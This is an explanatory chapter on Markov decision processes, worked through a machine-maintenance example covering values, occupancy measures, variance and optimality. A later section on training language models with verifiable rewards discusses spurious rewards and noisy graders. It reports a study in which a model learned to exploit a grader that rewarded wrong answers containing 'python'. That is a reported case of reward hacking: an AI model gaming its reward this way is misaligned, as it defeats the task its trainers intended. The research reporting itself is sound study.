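The chain contains less information than the model and policy we built it from. Under "coin flip", a worn machine either earns 2 and stays worn or earns −2 and becomes good, so its expected reward is 0. An unattended machine that earned nothing while worn and recovered by itself half the time would have the same chain and the same expected rewards. We can therefore work out the table's third row from the first two if we know that the operator tosses a fair coin, but we can't use the third row alone to work out what would happen if the operator stopped tossing coins.

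A history-based policy generally doesn't produce a Markov chain on the original states, as in the earlier example of the operator who runs a worn machine exactly once more.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value V^π(s) is the expected return when the process starts in state s and the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s, whatever π prescribes there, and follows π afterwards. Two equations connect them:

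V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a),

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

A state's value can differ from the reward it gives. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that wanders at random over a 5-by-5 grid, loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge, and discounts with γ = 0.9. One special square gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a square on the bottom edge. Its value is only 8.8, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge soon afterwards. Another gives a reward of 5 and sends the agent to a better square, and its value is 5.3. Both values would be higher if the agent moved sensibly instead of at random.

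One could in principle calculate V^π by listing all trajectories, multiplying each return by its probability and adding up. The Bellman equation avoids this. We start by splitting the return G into the first reward and the rest, G = r_0 + γG′, where G′ is the return counted afresh from step 1. Taking expected values gives

V^π(s) = r^π(s) + γ E[G′ | s_0 = s],

where E stands for the expected value. Next we split the last term according to the next state:

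E[G′ | s_0 = s] = Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s) E[G′ | s_0 = s, s_1 = s′].

Once we know that the process has reached s′, it no longer matters that it came from s. The environment responds only to the present state and action, and a stationary policy treats s′ at step 1 just as it would at step 0. The expected value of G′ is therefore V^π(s′), and we get

V^π(s) = r^π(s) + γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s) V^π(s′).

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Bellman's 1957 equation takes the maximum over decisions at this point, but here the policy is fixed, so we average over its decisions instead. Each state has one such equation, and *Dynamic Programming*, the next chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes them as a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as states.

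For the machine, there are two equations. The one for the good state is the same under all three policies:

V(good) = 10 + 0.8 × [0.75 V(good) + 0.25 V(worn)].

Moving 0.6 V(good) to the left leaves 0.4 V(good) = 10 + 0.2 V(worn), so

V(good) = 25 + 0.5 V(worn).

The equation for the worn state depends on the policy:

- Keep running: V(worn) = 2 + 0.8 V(worn), so V(worn) = 10 and V(good) = 30.
- Service when worn: V(worn) = −2 + 0.8 V(good) = 18 + 0.4 V(worn), so V(worn) = 30 and V(good) = 40.
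- Coin flip: V(worn) = 0 + 0.4 V(good) + 0.4 V(worn) = 10 + 0.6 V(worn), so V(worn) = 25 and V(good) = 37.5.

The action values follow from one further step of arithmetic:

| Policy | V(good) | V(worn) | Q(worn, run) | Q(worn, service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 30 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Service when worn | 40 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Coin flip | 37.5 | 25 | 22 | 28 |

The 22 in the first row is the expected return from servicing the machine once and then never again. The "keep running" policy never services the machine, but its action values include the return from doing so once, which makes them useful for improving a policy.

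The equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, 2019) gives a short proof. If there were two solutions, their difference d would satisfy d(s) = γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s) d(s′). The sum is an average of the numbers d(s′), so its absolute value cannot exceed the largest absolute value among them. For the machine, the largest absolute difference would be at most 0.8 times itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

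Without discounting, whether a state has a finite value can depend on the policy. *Dynamic Programming* has a 4-by-4 grid on which every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the top-left or bottom-right corner. An agent that moves at random eventually reaches one of those corners, and the value of each starting square is minus the average number of moves this takes, ranging from −14 to −22. An agent that always moves up reaches one of them only from the left-hand column. From any other starting square, it pushes against the top wall forever, and its total reward falls without limit.

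With thousands of states, people often solve the equations by repeated substitution. They start with a guess for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guesses. For "service when worn", starting from zero, the guesses for good and worn go from 0 and 0 to 10 and −2, then to 15.6 and 6, then to 20.56 and 10.48. When the first guess is zero, the guess after k rounds is the expected return over the first k steps. The RL Theory lecture shows that each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. After twenty rounds, the guesses are within half a unit of the exact values, 40 and 30.

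If T is unknown, an agent can still estimate the values from experience. Sutton and Barto describe averaging the returns that followed each visit to a state. This average approaches V^π(s) as the number of visits grows.

### One toss or many

An operator could toss a coin once, before the first step, to choose between "keep running" and "service when worn", and stick with the result. The expected return is then (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 from a good machine and (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 from a worn one. "Coin flip", which uses fresh tosses, has higher expected returns of 37.5 and 25, although both methods give a worn machine an even chance of service the first time it wears out.

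The reason is how long an unlucky toss lasts. Suppose the machine is worn now. The operator who tosses afresh each time gets 28 on average after a lucky toss and 22 after an unlucky one, because an unlucky toss affects only one step before the next chance. The operator who keeps the result gets 30 after a lucky toss and 10 after an unlucky one. Tossing again risks losing the good outcome, which lowers the average after a lucky toss by 2, but it also offers a way out of the bad one, which raises the average after an unlucky toss by 12. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the average gain is (12 − 2) / 2 = 5.

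In terms of the chains, "coin flip" averages the transition probabilities and the expected rewards of the other two policies, whereas the single toss averages their values. These would come to the same thing if the value were a straight-line function of the transition probabilities, but it isn't. If the operator services a worn machine with probability p at each step, the Bellman equation gives

V(worn) = (10 + 80p) / (1 + 2p).

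This rises steeply at first and then flattens out, increasing by 15 between p = 0 and p = 1/2 but by only 5 between p = 1/2 and p = 1.

The average number of extra runs also doesn't determine the value. An operator who runs every newly worn machine exactly once more and then services it gives it the same average number of extra runs as "coin flip" does. But the value of a newly worn machine under that policy is about 24.1, slightly below the 25 under "coin flip". Under "coin flip", the service sometimes happens earlier and sometimes later than under the fixed policy, and because of discounting, an earlier service raises the value more than an equally late one lowers it.

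The Bellman equation for "coin flip" does not hold for the single toss. Putting 35 and 20 into its right-hand side for a worn machine gives 0.8 × (0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 20) = 22, not 20. The derivation assumed that the agent treats the next state as if the process had just begun there, but this operator has already tossed the coin. A worn machine is worth 20 only before the toss, and 10 or 30 after it. Adding the result of the toss to the state makes the equation hold, but doubles the number of states.

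Game theorists call a single random choice among deterministic policies a mixed strategy, and a fresh random choice at each step a behavioural strategy. According to Kuhn's theorem, every strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind as long as the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) converts a mixed strategy into a behavioural one by randomising, at each step, only over the deterministic policies that could have produced the history so far. When the machine first wears out, both policies are still possible, so the operator services it with probability 1/2. If the operator runs it, only "keep running" fits the history from then on, so the operator must run it every time. This is the history-based stochastic policy from the table of classes. The operator can toss the coin before the first step or when the machine first wears out with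 the same result, so the difference between 35 and 37.5 comes from remembering the toss.

In the other direction, one could imitate "coin flip", which needs no memory, by tossing infinitely many coins before the first step and writing down all the results. Kuhn proved the theorem for finite games and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite ones, as *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) recounts. The extension needs unlimited memory. Main and Randour show that a device with finite memory cannot, in general, replace fresh random choices with a single random choice at the start.

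### Discounted visits

A value combines how often the agent does each thing with how much that thing pays. We can separate the two by counting visits. The discounted visits to a pair of state and action are

ν^π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where ν is the Greek letter nu and the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The literature calls this quantity the occupancy measure. Because every step includes exactly one pair, the discounted visits to all pairs add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

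One can calculate them without listing trajectories, by keeping accounts of arrivals. The visits to a state are those at the start plus those that come from elsewhere one step later, and so count for 0.8 as much. Write g and w for the discounted visits to good and worn, starting from a good machine. Under "keep running", a machine can be good only at the start or after having been good before, so g = 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 g. This gives g = 2.5, and the other 2.5 visits go to worn. Under "service when worn", the equations are

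g = 1 + 0.6g + 0.8w and w = 0.2g,

which give g = 25/6 and w = 5/6.

To get back the value, we multiply each pair's visits by its reward:

V^π(s_0) = Σ_s Σ_a ν^π(s,a) R(s,a).

For "keep running" this is 2.5 × 10 + 2.5 × 2 = 30, and for "service when worn" it is 25/6 × 10 + 5/6 × (−2) = 40. The policy and the transitions affect only the visits, which are then multiplied by the rewards. If the price of a service rose from 2 to 5, the value of "service when worn" would fall by 3 × 5/6 = 2.5, which we can calculate without solving the Bellman equation again.

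| Policy, starting from good | good, run | worn, run | worn, service | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 5/2 | 5/2 | 0 | 30 |
| Service when worn | 25/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 40 |
| Coin flip | 15/4 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 37.5 |
| One toss, kept for good | 10/3 | 5/4 | 5/12 | 35 |

Discounted visits give more weight to earlier steps, so they differ from long-run frequencies. Under "keep running", the machine eventually spends all its time worn, but half of its discounted visits are to good because the good steps come first. Discounted visits equal the ordinary expected number of visits in a process that has a 0.2 chance of stopping after each step. Some authors multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. Volkan Cevher defines them this way in a 2025 reinforcement learning lecture at EPFL and interprets the result as a normalised visiting frequency. Under "service when worn", this frequency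 is 5/6 for good and 1/6 for worn.

Discounted visits also show how much a stationary policy can reproduce of one that uses memory. The RL Theory lecture proves that for any policy and any start distribution, some stationary policy has exactly the same discounted visits, and hence the same expected return. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) examines this for the policies that arise in practice, such as ensembles of policies and policies that change while they learn. To find the matching policy, we take the share of each action in the visits to a state:

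π′(a|s) = ν^π(s,a) / Σ_b ν^π(s,b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. For the single toss, the share of service in the visits to worn is (5/12) / (5/4 + 5/12) = 1/4. An operator who services a worn machine with probability 1/4, deciding afresh each time, also gets 35 from a good machine and 20 from a worn one. The probability is 1/4, although the coin was fair, because an operator committed to "keep running" makes three times as many discounted visits to worn as one committed to "service when worn".

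Two policies with equal visits can still give trajectories different probabilities. Under the single toss, half of all machines never get a service, while under the fresh one-in-four chance, every machine that wears out eventually gets one with probability 1. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that every mixed policy in an MDP has a "realization-equivalent" memoryless policy. This is right for the expected return from a given start, but the machine is a counterexample if "realization-equivalent" means that every trajectory keeps its probability.

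The RL Theory lecture warns that the matching policy can also depend on where the process starts. The single toss happens to give 1/4 from either state. But suppose an operator never services on the first step and services every worn machine after that. If the machine starts good, the restriction has no effect and the value is 40. If it starts worn, it runs once before its service, and the value is 2 + 0.8 × 30 = 26. A stationary policy matches the first value only if it always services a worn machine, and the second only if it does so with probability 4/7. No stationary policy matches both, because under every stationary policy V(good) = 25 + 0.5 V(worn), so a value of 26 for worn would require 38 for good, not 40.

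## Random rewards: when the average is enough

The formula that combines discounted visits with rewards uses one reward for each state-action pair. A real machine rarely earns the same amount on every run, because orders, prices and defects vary. *Decision Processes* attributes this variation to variables that the model leaves out, and defines R as the expected reward. Below, r(s,a) is that expected reward.

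At each step, the policy may choose the action at random, and the environment may draw the reward and the next state at random. Suppose a good machine earns 20 or 0 on each run, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and its operator follows "coin flip", tossing a separate coin to decide when to service it. When the machine wears out is also random. Replacing the reward by its mean of 10 removes the randomness in the reward, but the operator's choices and the machine's wear remain random.

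### Why the mean is enough

The proof rests on the linearity of expectation: the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another. If r_t is the random reward at step t, the expected return is therefore

E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] = Σ_t γ^t E[r_t].

To find E[r_t], we sort the cases by the state and action at step t:

E[r_t] = Σ_s Σ_a Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a).

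Substituting this into the first equation and summing over the steps gives the earlier formula for V^π(s_0), the discounted visits to each pair multiplied by its reward, with the mean r(s,a) as the reward. The visits depend only on the start, the transitions and the policy, so replacing each random reward by its mean changes neither the visits nor the value. The proof doesn't assume that the reward and the next state are independent, so it also covers a machine that earns less on the run that wears it out.

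The argument assumes that the expected return is the right way to compare policies, that the operator already knows the model and so has nothing to learn from the rewards, and that the means are finite. Suppose instead that a good run earned 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite. "Keep running" and "service when worn" would then both have an infinite expected return from a good machine, so we could not rank them.

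Policies that depend on past rewards need separate treatment, because changing the rewards can change the actions they choose. Suppose an operator services a worn machine if its last good run paid 20, and otherwise never services it again. If good runs pay 20 or 0, this rule is worth 33.75 starting from a good machine. If they always pay 10, the operator never services the machine, and the rule is worth 30. But the operator uses the rewards only to randomize the decision. Tossing a coin each time the machine wears out, to choose between servicing it and never servicing it again, would be worth 33.75 in both cases. With a known model, therefore, using past rewards can't raise the best attainable value.

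### Three machines with the same mean

The mean doesn't show how widely returns vary. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. We can compare the earlier steady machine (always 10 for a good run) and linked machine (12 if it stays good, 4 if it wears out) with the double-or-nothing machine, which gives 20 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it wears out.

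All three average 10 for a good run, so under "service when worn" a good machine is worth 40 and a worn one 30 in every case.

Let M(s) be the variance of the return from state s under a stationary policy. Once we know the first reward R and the next state s′, the expected return is R + γV(s′), and the remaining variance is γ²M(s′), because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The total variance is the variance of the first quantity plus the average of the second:

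M(s) = Var(R + γV(s′)) + γ²E[M(s′)].

A service has a certain reward and a certain result, so M(worn) = 0.64 M(good). Writing v for the one-step variance Var(R + γV(s′)) in the good state, we get

M(good) = v + 0.64 × [0.75 M(good) + 0.25 × 0.64 M(good)] = v + 0.5824 M(good),

and hence M(good) = v / 0.4176.

We still need to find v. The discounted value of the next state is 32 if the machine stays good and 24 if it wears out. On the steady machine, R + γV(s′) is 42 with probability 0.75 and 34 with probability 0.25, so the variance is 8² × 0.75 × 0.25 = 12. On the linked machine, the two totals are 44 and 28, and the variance is 16² × 0.75 × 0.25 = 48. On the double-or-nothing machine, the reward is independent of wear, so its variance of 100 adds to the 12 from the next state, for a total of 112.

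| Machine | One-step variance v | Variance of the return from good | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 12 | 28.7 | 5.4 | 23.3 and 50 |
| Linked | 48 | 114.9 | 10.7 | 6.7 and 60 |
| Double or nothing | 112 | 268.2 | 16.4 | −4.4 and 100 |

The link between reward and wear matters as much as the spread of the reward. The earlier lottery machine also gives a reward of 12 three times in four and 4 otherwise, but independently of wear. Its one-step variance is 12 + 12 = 24, and the variance of its return is 57.5, half that of the linked machine. The linked machine's variance is higher because a low reward always comes with a worse next state.

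The equation for M has the same form as the Bellman equation, with v in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. We can therefore split the variance by source, counting visits with a discount of 0.64 per step. For "coin flip" on the double-or-nothing machine, starting from good, the variance of the return is 271.8. Of this, 224.9 comes from the reward draws, 42.2 from the timing of wear, and 4.8 from the operator's coin.

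### When the spread matters

Puterman and Chan use the term "risk neutral" for a decision-maker who looks only at expected reward. Such a person is indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. A risk-averse person prefers the certain $100, and a risk-seeking one prefers the gamble. They give the example of a football coach who takes chances when the team is behind late in the game and plays safe when it is ahead.

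Such preferences can be described with a utility function, which measures how much each amount is worth to the person. The square root is a risk-averse utility function, giving the certain $100 a utility of 10 and the gamble an average utility of about 7.1. If the operator applies a utility function to each reward separately and adds up the results, the earlier proof still works with mean utility in place of mean reward. With the square root, a good run has a mean utility of 3.16 on the steady machine, 3.10 on the linked one and 2.24 on the double-or-nothing one. If the operator cares about the return as a whole, as someone who has to cover a fixed debt would, no single number per state and action is enough, because how risky the next choice is depends on what the machine has already earned.

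Limits on variance have a similar effect. Suppose the double-or-nothing machine starts out worn, and the operator wants the highest expected return with a variance of at most 100:

| Policy, starting from worn | Expected return | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 10 | 0 |
| Service when worn | 30 | 171.6 |
| Service a worn machine with probability 1/5 at each step | 18.6 | 97.3 |
| Run it worn for two steps, then follow "service when worn" | 22.8 | 70.3 |

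Of the two deterministic stationary policies, only "keep running" meets the limit. A randomized policy does better, and one that waits does better still, because discounting shrinks the variance of later rewards. On the steady machine, "service when worn" has a variance of 18.4 from the same start and would be the best choice, so under this limit two machines with the same r(s,a) need different policies.

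*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that, in problems with a finite horizon, random policies and policies that use the history can do better once the variance counts. It also proves that finding the highest mean under a limit on variance is NP-hard in some cases, so no known method is fast on every instance. Working backwards from the end is no longer enough, because whether a risky action is acceptable in a state depends on how the process got there. In the table, the service is too risky at the first step but acceptable at the third.

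Calculating the variance of a given policy is much easier than searching for the best policy. Satia (1978), in *Mean Variance Optimality Criteria for Discounted Markov Decision Process*, accounted for both the variability of rewards within each period and the variability due to transitions, and identified a case in which random policies are unnecessary. In 1982, Matthew Sobel derived expressions for the variance of a given policy. Benito (1982), in *Calculating the variance in Markov-processes with random reward*, treated processes with and without discounting and checked a numerical example by simulation. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* points out that Sobel's expressions are quadratic in the transition probabilities and do not lead to a convex problem, the kind in which step-by-step improvement cannot get stuck short of the best answer.

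In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos proposed learning the whole distribution of the return. They started from the fact that the random return from a state has the same distribution as R + γG′, where G′ is the random return from the next state. Their program kept a probability for each of 51 possible returns and learned to play Atari video games better than a comparable program that kept only averages. It still chose the action with the highest mean, so its advantage came from better learning rather than from treating risk differently.

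### When the rewards are unknown

The second premise matters when the operator doesn't know r(s,a) and has to estimate it, because the spread of the rewards determines how much data that takes. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. To reduce it to 1 for the reward of a good run, the operator needs one run of the steady machine, 12 of the linked one and 100 of the double-or-nothing one. Estimating V(good) to the same standard error by averaging whole returns takes about 29, 115 and 268 trajectories, respectively.

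A decision may need much less precision than that. Repeating the earlier calculation with an unknown mean shows that servicing a worn machine is worthwhile whenever a good run earns more than 4 on average, and the true average is 10. On the steady machine, one run is enough to decide. On the double-or-nothing machine, there is a 1 in 5 chance that every run before the first breakdown earns 0. An operator who estimated the average from those runs alone would conclude that service is a waste of money and never order it. The machine would then stay worn, and there would be no more good runs to correct the mistake.

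Past rewards now carry information that states and actions do not. Suppose the operator thinks there are two equally likely possibilities: a good run pays 20 half the time, or it never pays. A single payment of 20 proves the first, while three zeros in a row reduce its probability from 1/2 to 1/9. A sensible policy depends on this probability, so it has to become part of the state, as the probability of wear did for the covered machine.

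### Rewards unrelated to the answer

Language models can be trained to solve mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model is the policy, the problem is the state, and we can treat the whole written answer as a single action. A program compares the final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely.

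In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of them.

| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 for the correct result | 29.1 |
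| 1 for the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| 1 for a particular wrong result | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 by a fair coin | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting any result in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin is the hardest row to explain. Its mean reward is 0.5 for every answer to every problem, so all policies have the same expected return. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that the true gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise the expected return, is therefore exactly zero. Averaged over many runs, accuracy should stay flat.

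The theorem about means concerns the value of a fixed policy, so this result doesn't contradict it. Under the coin, the expected reward stays at 0.5 whatever the language model learns, while the share of correct answers rises. The theorem also doesn't cover how a training algorithm reacts to individual draws. The algorithm here, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer received the mean of 0.5, all the scores would be 0 and the language model would not change. Shao and colleagues ran an equivalent test in which every reward was 0, and accuracy did not change. With coins that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points.

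The proposed cause is clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). Once a rewarded token is 20 per cent more likely than it was when the language model wrote the answer, GRPO stops pushing it up. A token with probability 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so without clipping the pushes cancel on average. With clipping, rare tokens lose some of their upward pushes but common ones don't, so the language model does more of what it already tended to do.

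For this language model, that happened to help. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained Python code, which it could not run. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. Training with rewards decided by coin toss raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Random rewards brought little or no gain to Llama and OLMo2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. Code cannot fully explain the gains, however, because on MATH-500, rewarding wrong results worked just as well when answers also had to avoid Python.

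Experiments on the algorithm support part of this account. Oertell and colleagues found that under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the true gradient but changed considerably with GRPO and a related clipped algorithm. GRPO raised accuracy in one run and lowered it in another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, using two equally good actions, and the policy drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start.

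Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger part is mostly noise that cancels over many updates, while a small bias can accumulate. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. Shao and colleagues had also sometimes seen gains without clipping, but not reliably.

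Other critics question the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues conclude that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data and that random rewards helped it recall answers. They then generated new arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. On these, correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying particular layers of the network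 where the model switches from reasoning to recall.

The starting score is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training when they left out the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to this higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what prompting alone achieves.

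Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't explain everything. A Llama version trained on the output of a stronger language model also gained from random rewards, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen language model gained less. They attribute the difference to strength, arguing that random rewards do less damage when most sampled answers are already right. But they also describe both the original Llama and the stronger language model as contaminated on MATH-500, so this comparison does not rule out memorization. The gain disappeared on the fresh arithmetic problems, which are a cleaner test.

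In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues name clipping as the cause, which they had left more open in the first version. They also say that such gains need not reflect real improvements in capability. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they recommend using random and other spurious rewards as controls. If a new reward improves a model no more than a random one does, we can't learn much about the new reward from the gain.

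### Graders that make mistakes

A grader that is sometimes wrong differs from a coin because its verdicts still depend on the answer. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.3. A policy that answers correctly with probability q has an expected reward of

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.

The expected reward rises with q, so the grader ranks policies correctly on average despite its many errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) call the slope J in *Rate or Fate?*, where J is the probability that the grader accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. When J is zero, all policies have the same expected reward, and when it is negative, worse policies have higher expected rewards.

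Rad and colleagues predict that, in a simplified setting, GRPO training with such a grader eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader, but more slowly, for any positive J. After t steps, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader, but in proportion to 1/t if the grader sometimes rejects right answers. They tested the role of J by adding errors to the grading of Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

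The final accuracy is less predictable in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40 per cent of the problems, and 75.9 per cent when the grader made no errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed its verdicts on 30 per cent of the problems (J = 0.4). The kind of error also affects accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 20.8 per cent without errors. With J = 0.3, it was 16.0 per cent when most errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6 per cent when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

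If we know both error rates, we can correct the mean. For the grader above, we subtract 0.3 from each reward and divide by 0.5, so an accepted answer gets 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same as with a perfect grader. The correction also widens the spread of the rewards, and more so as J shrinks. Gupta and Joshi note that it has to come after GRPO's subtraction and division within each group, which would otherwise cancel it.

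All of this assumes that the grader treats every right answer alike and every wrong answer alike. If it gives extra reward for a phrase, the mean reward r(s,a) is wrong for answers that contain the phrase, and more data won't correct it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the grader accepted wrong arithmetic answers if they contained the word "python". After training, the language model got 0.6 per cent of the problems right, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct grader. It had no access to the grader and only learned which answers earned reward. When a similar flaw took effect only half the time, the language model did not learn to exploit it, because the phrase brought too little extra reward on average.

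## Random policies: when choosing by chance helps

An agent can't control the randomness in its rewards, but it can choose whether to follow a random policy. For the machine, doing so seems a poor choice, since "coin flip" is worth 37.5 starting from a good machine and "service when worn" is worth 40. Two theorems from the 1960s explain why. In a finite, fully observable MDP with a discounted return, an agent can do as well as possible without using memory or chance. Chance can help when one of these conditions fails.

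### Replacing memory with chance

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, considered processes with finitely many states and actions and a known starting state. They called a policy memoryless if it depends only on the present state and the step number. They proved that for every policy, however much of the history it uses, there is a memoryless policy that gives each state-action pair the same probability at every step as the original policy does. The memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random.

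They built it from the original policy. Let p_t(s,a) be the probability that, under the original policy, the process is in state s at step t and the agent takes action a. In state s at step t, the new policy takes action a with probability

p_t(s,a) / Σ_b p_t(s,b).

This is the same kind of share as for discounted visits, but computed separately at each step. The proof is by induction. Both policies start in the same state. If their state-action probabilities agree at step t, the probabilities of the next state agree too, because each one equals Σ_s Σ_a p_t(s,a) T(s′|s,a), and the policy enters this sum only through p_t. In each next state, the new policy chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share at step t + 1, so the state-action probabilities also agree at step t + 1.

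Take the operator who runs a newly worn machine exactly once more and then services it. If the machine starts out good at step 0, the memoryless replacement services a worn machine with these probabilities:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of service | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.49 | close to 0.5 |

At step 1, every worn machine is newly worn, so none is serviced. At step 2, a quarter of all machines have already had their extra run and 3/16 are newly worn, so 4/7 of the worn machines are serviced. The replacement policy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so it services some machines too early and runs others twice, but the proportions at each step are still correct.

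Because the two policies give each state-action pair the same probability at each step, they have the same expected reward at each step. They therefore have the same expected total reward over any horizon, the same expected discounted return and the same long-run average reward. The stationary policy that matches discounted visits is guaranteed to preserve only the expected discounted return. Neither replacement necessarily preserves the variance of the return, which depends on how rewards at different steps of a trajectory are correlated.

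A single policy that may choose actions at random at each step can match any random choice among policies made at the start. Kuhn's theorem implies this for games, and Strauch and Veinott confirmed it for MDPs in *A property of sequential control processes* (1966).

### One best action in each state

The second theorem shows that chance is unnecessary too, because every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. Blackwell proved a stronger result in 1962. As *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* recounts, he showed that a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. For the machine, "service when worn" is optimal for every γ from 4/11 up to 1.

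The proof starts from the optimality equation, which takes the largest action value where the Bellman equation for a fixed policy takes an average:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ].

Write Q*(s,a) for the expression in brackets. For the machine, the equation for the good state is the familiar V*(good) = 25 + 0.5 V*(worn), and the one for the worn state is

V*(worn) = max of 2 + 0.8 V*(worn) and −2 + 0.8 V*(good).

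The solution is V*(good) = 40 and V*(worn) = 30, since the two entries are then 26 and 30.

The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* show that this equation also has exactly one solution. The earlier argument for a fixed policy still works, because taking a maximum cannot widen the gap between two guesses.

Next comes the key step. Let the agent follow any policy, random or not, with any amount of memory. After history h_t, the expected reward plus the discounted V* of the next state is

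Σ_a π(a|h_t) Q*(s_t,a) ≤ max over a of Q*(s_t,a) = V*(s_t).

The left side is an average of action values, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Applying this at each of the first n steps shows that the expected return over those steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the state reached, is at most V*(s_0). As n grows, the γⁿ term goes to zero, so no policy has an expected return above V*(s_0).

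A policy that chooses an action with the largest Q* in each state attains V*. Under this policy, the average of Q* over the chosen actions equals the maximum, so V* solves the policy's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so V* is the policy's value. The same rule applies at every step because the optimality equation doesn't depend on time.

The same argument shows exactly how much return any other policy loses. Running a worn machine has an action value of 26, while the best action has a value of 30, so each run reduces the return by 4, multiplied by the discount for when it happens. The discounted number of such runs is 5/8 under "coin flip", which therefore loses 5/8 × 4 = 2.5, and 5/2 under "keep running", which loses 10. A stochastic policy loses nothing only if the actions it mixes are tied for the best.

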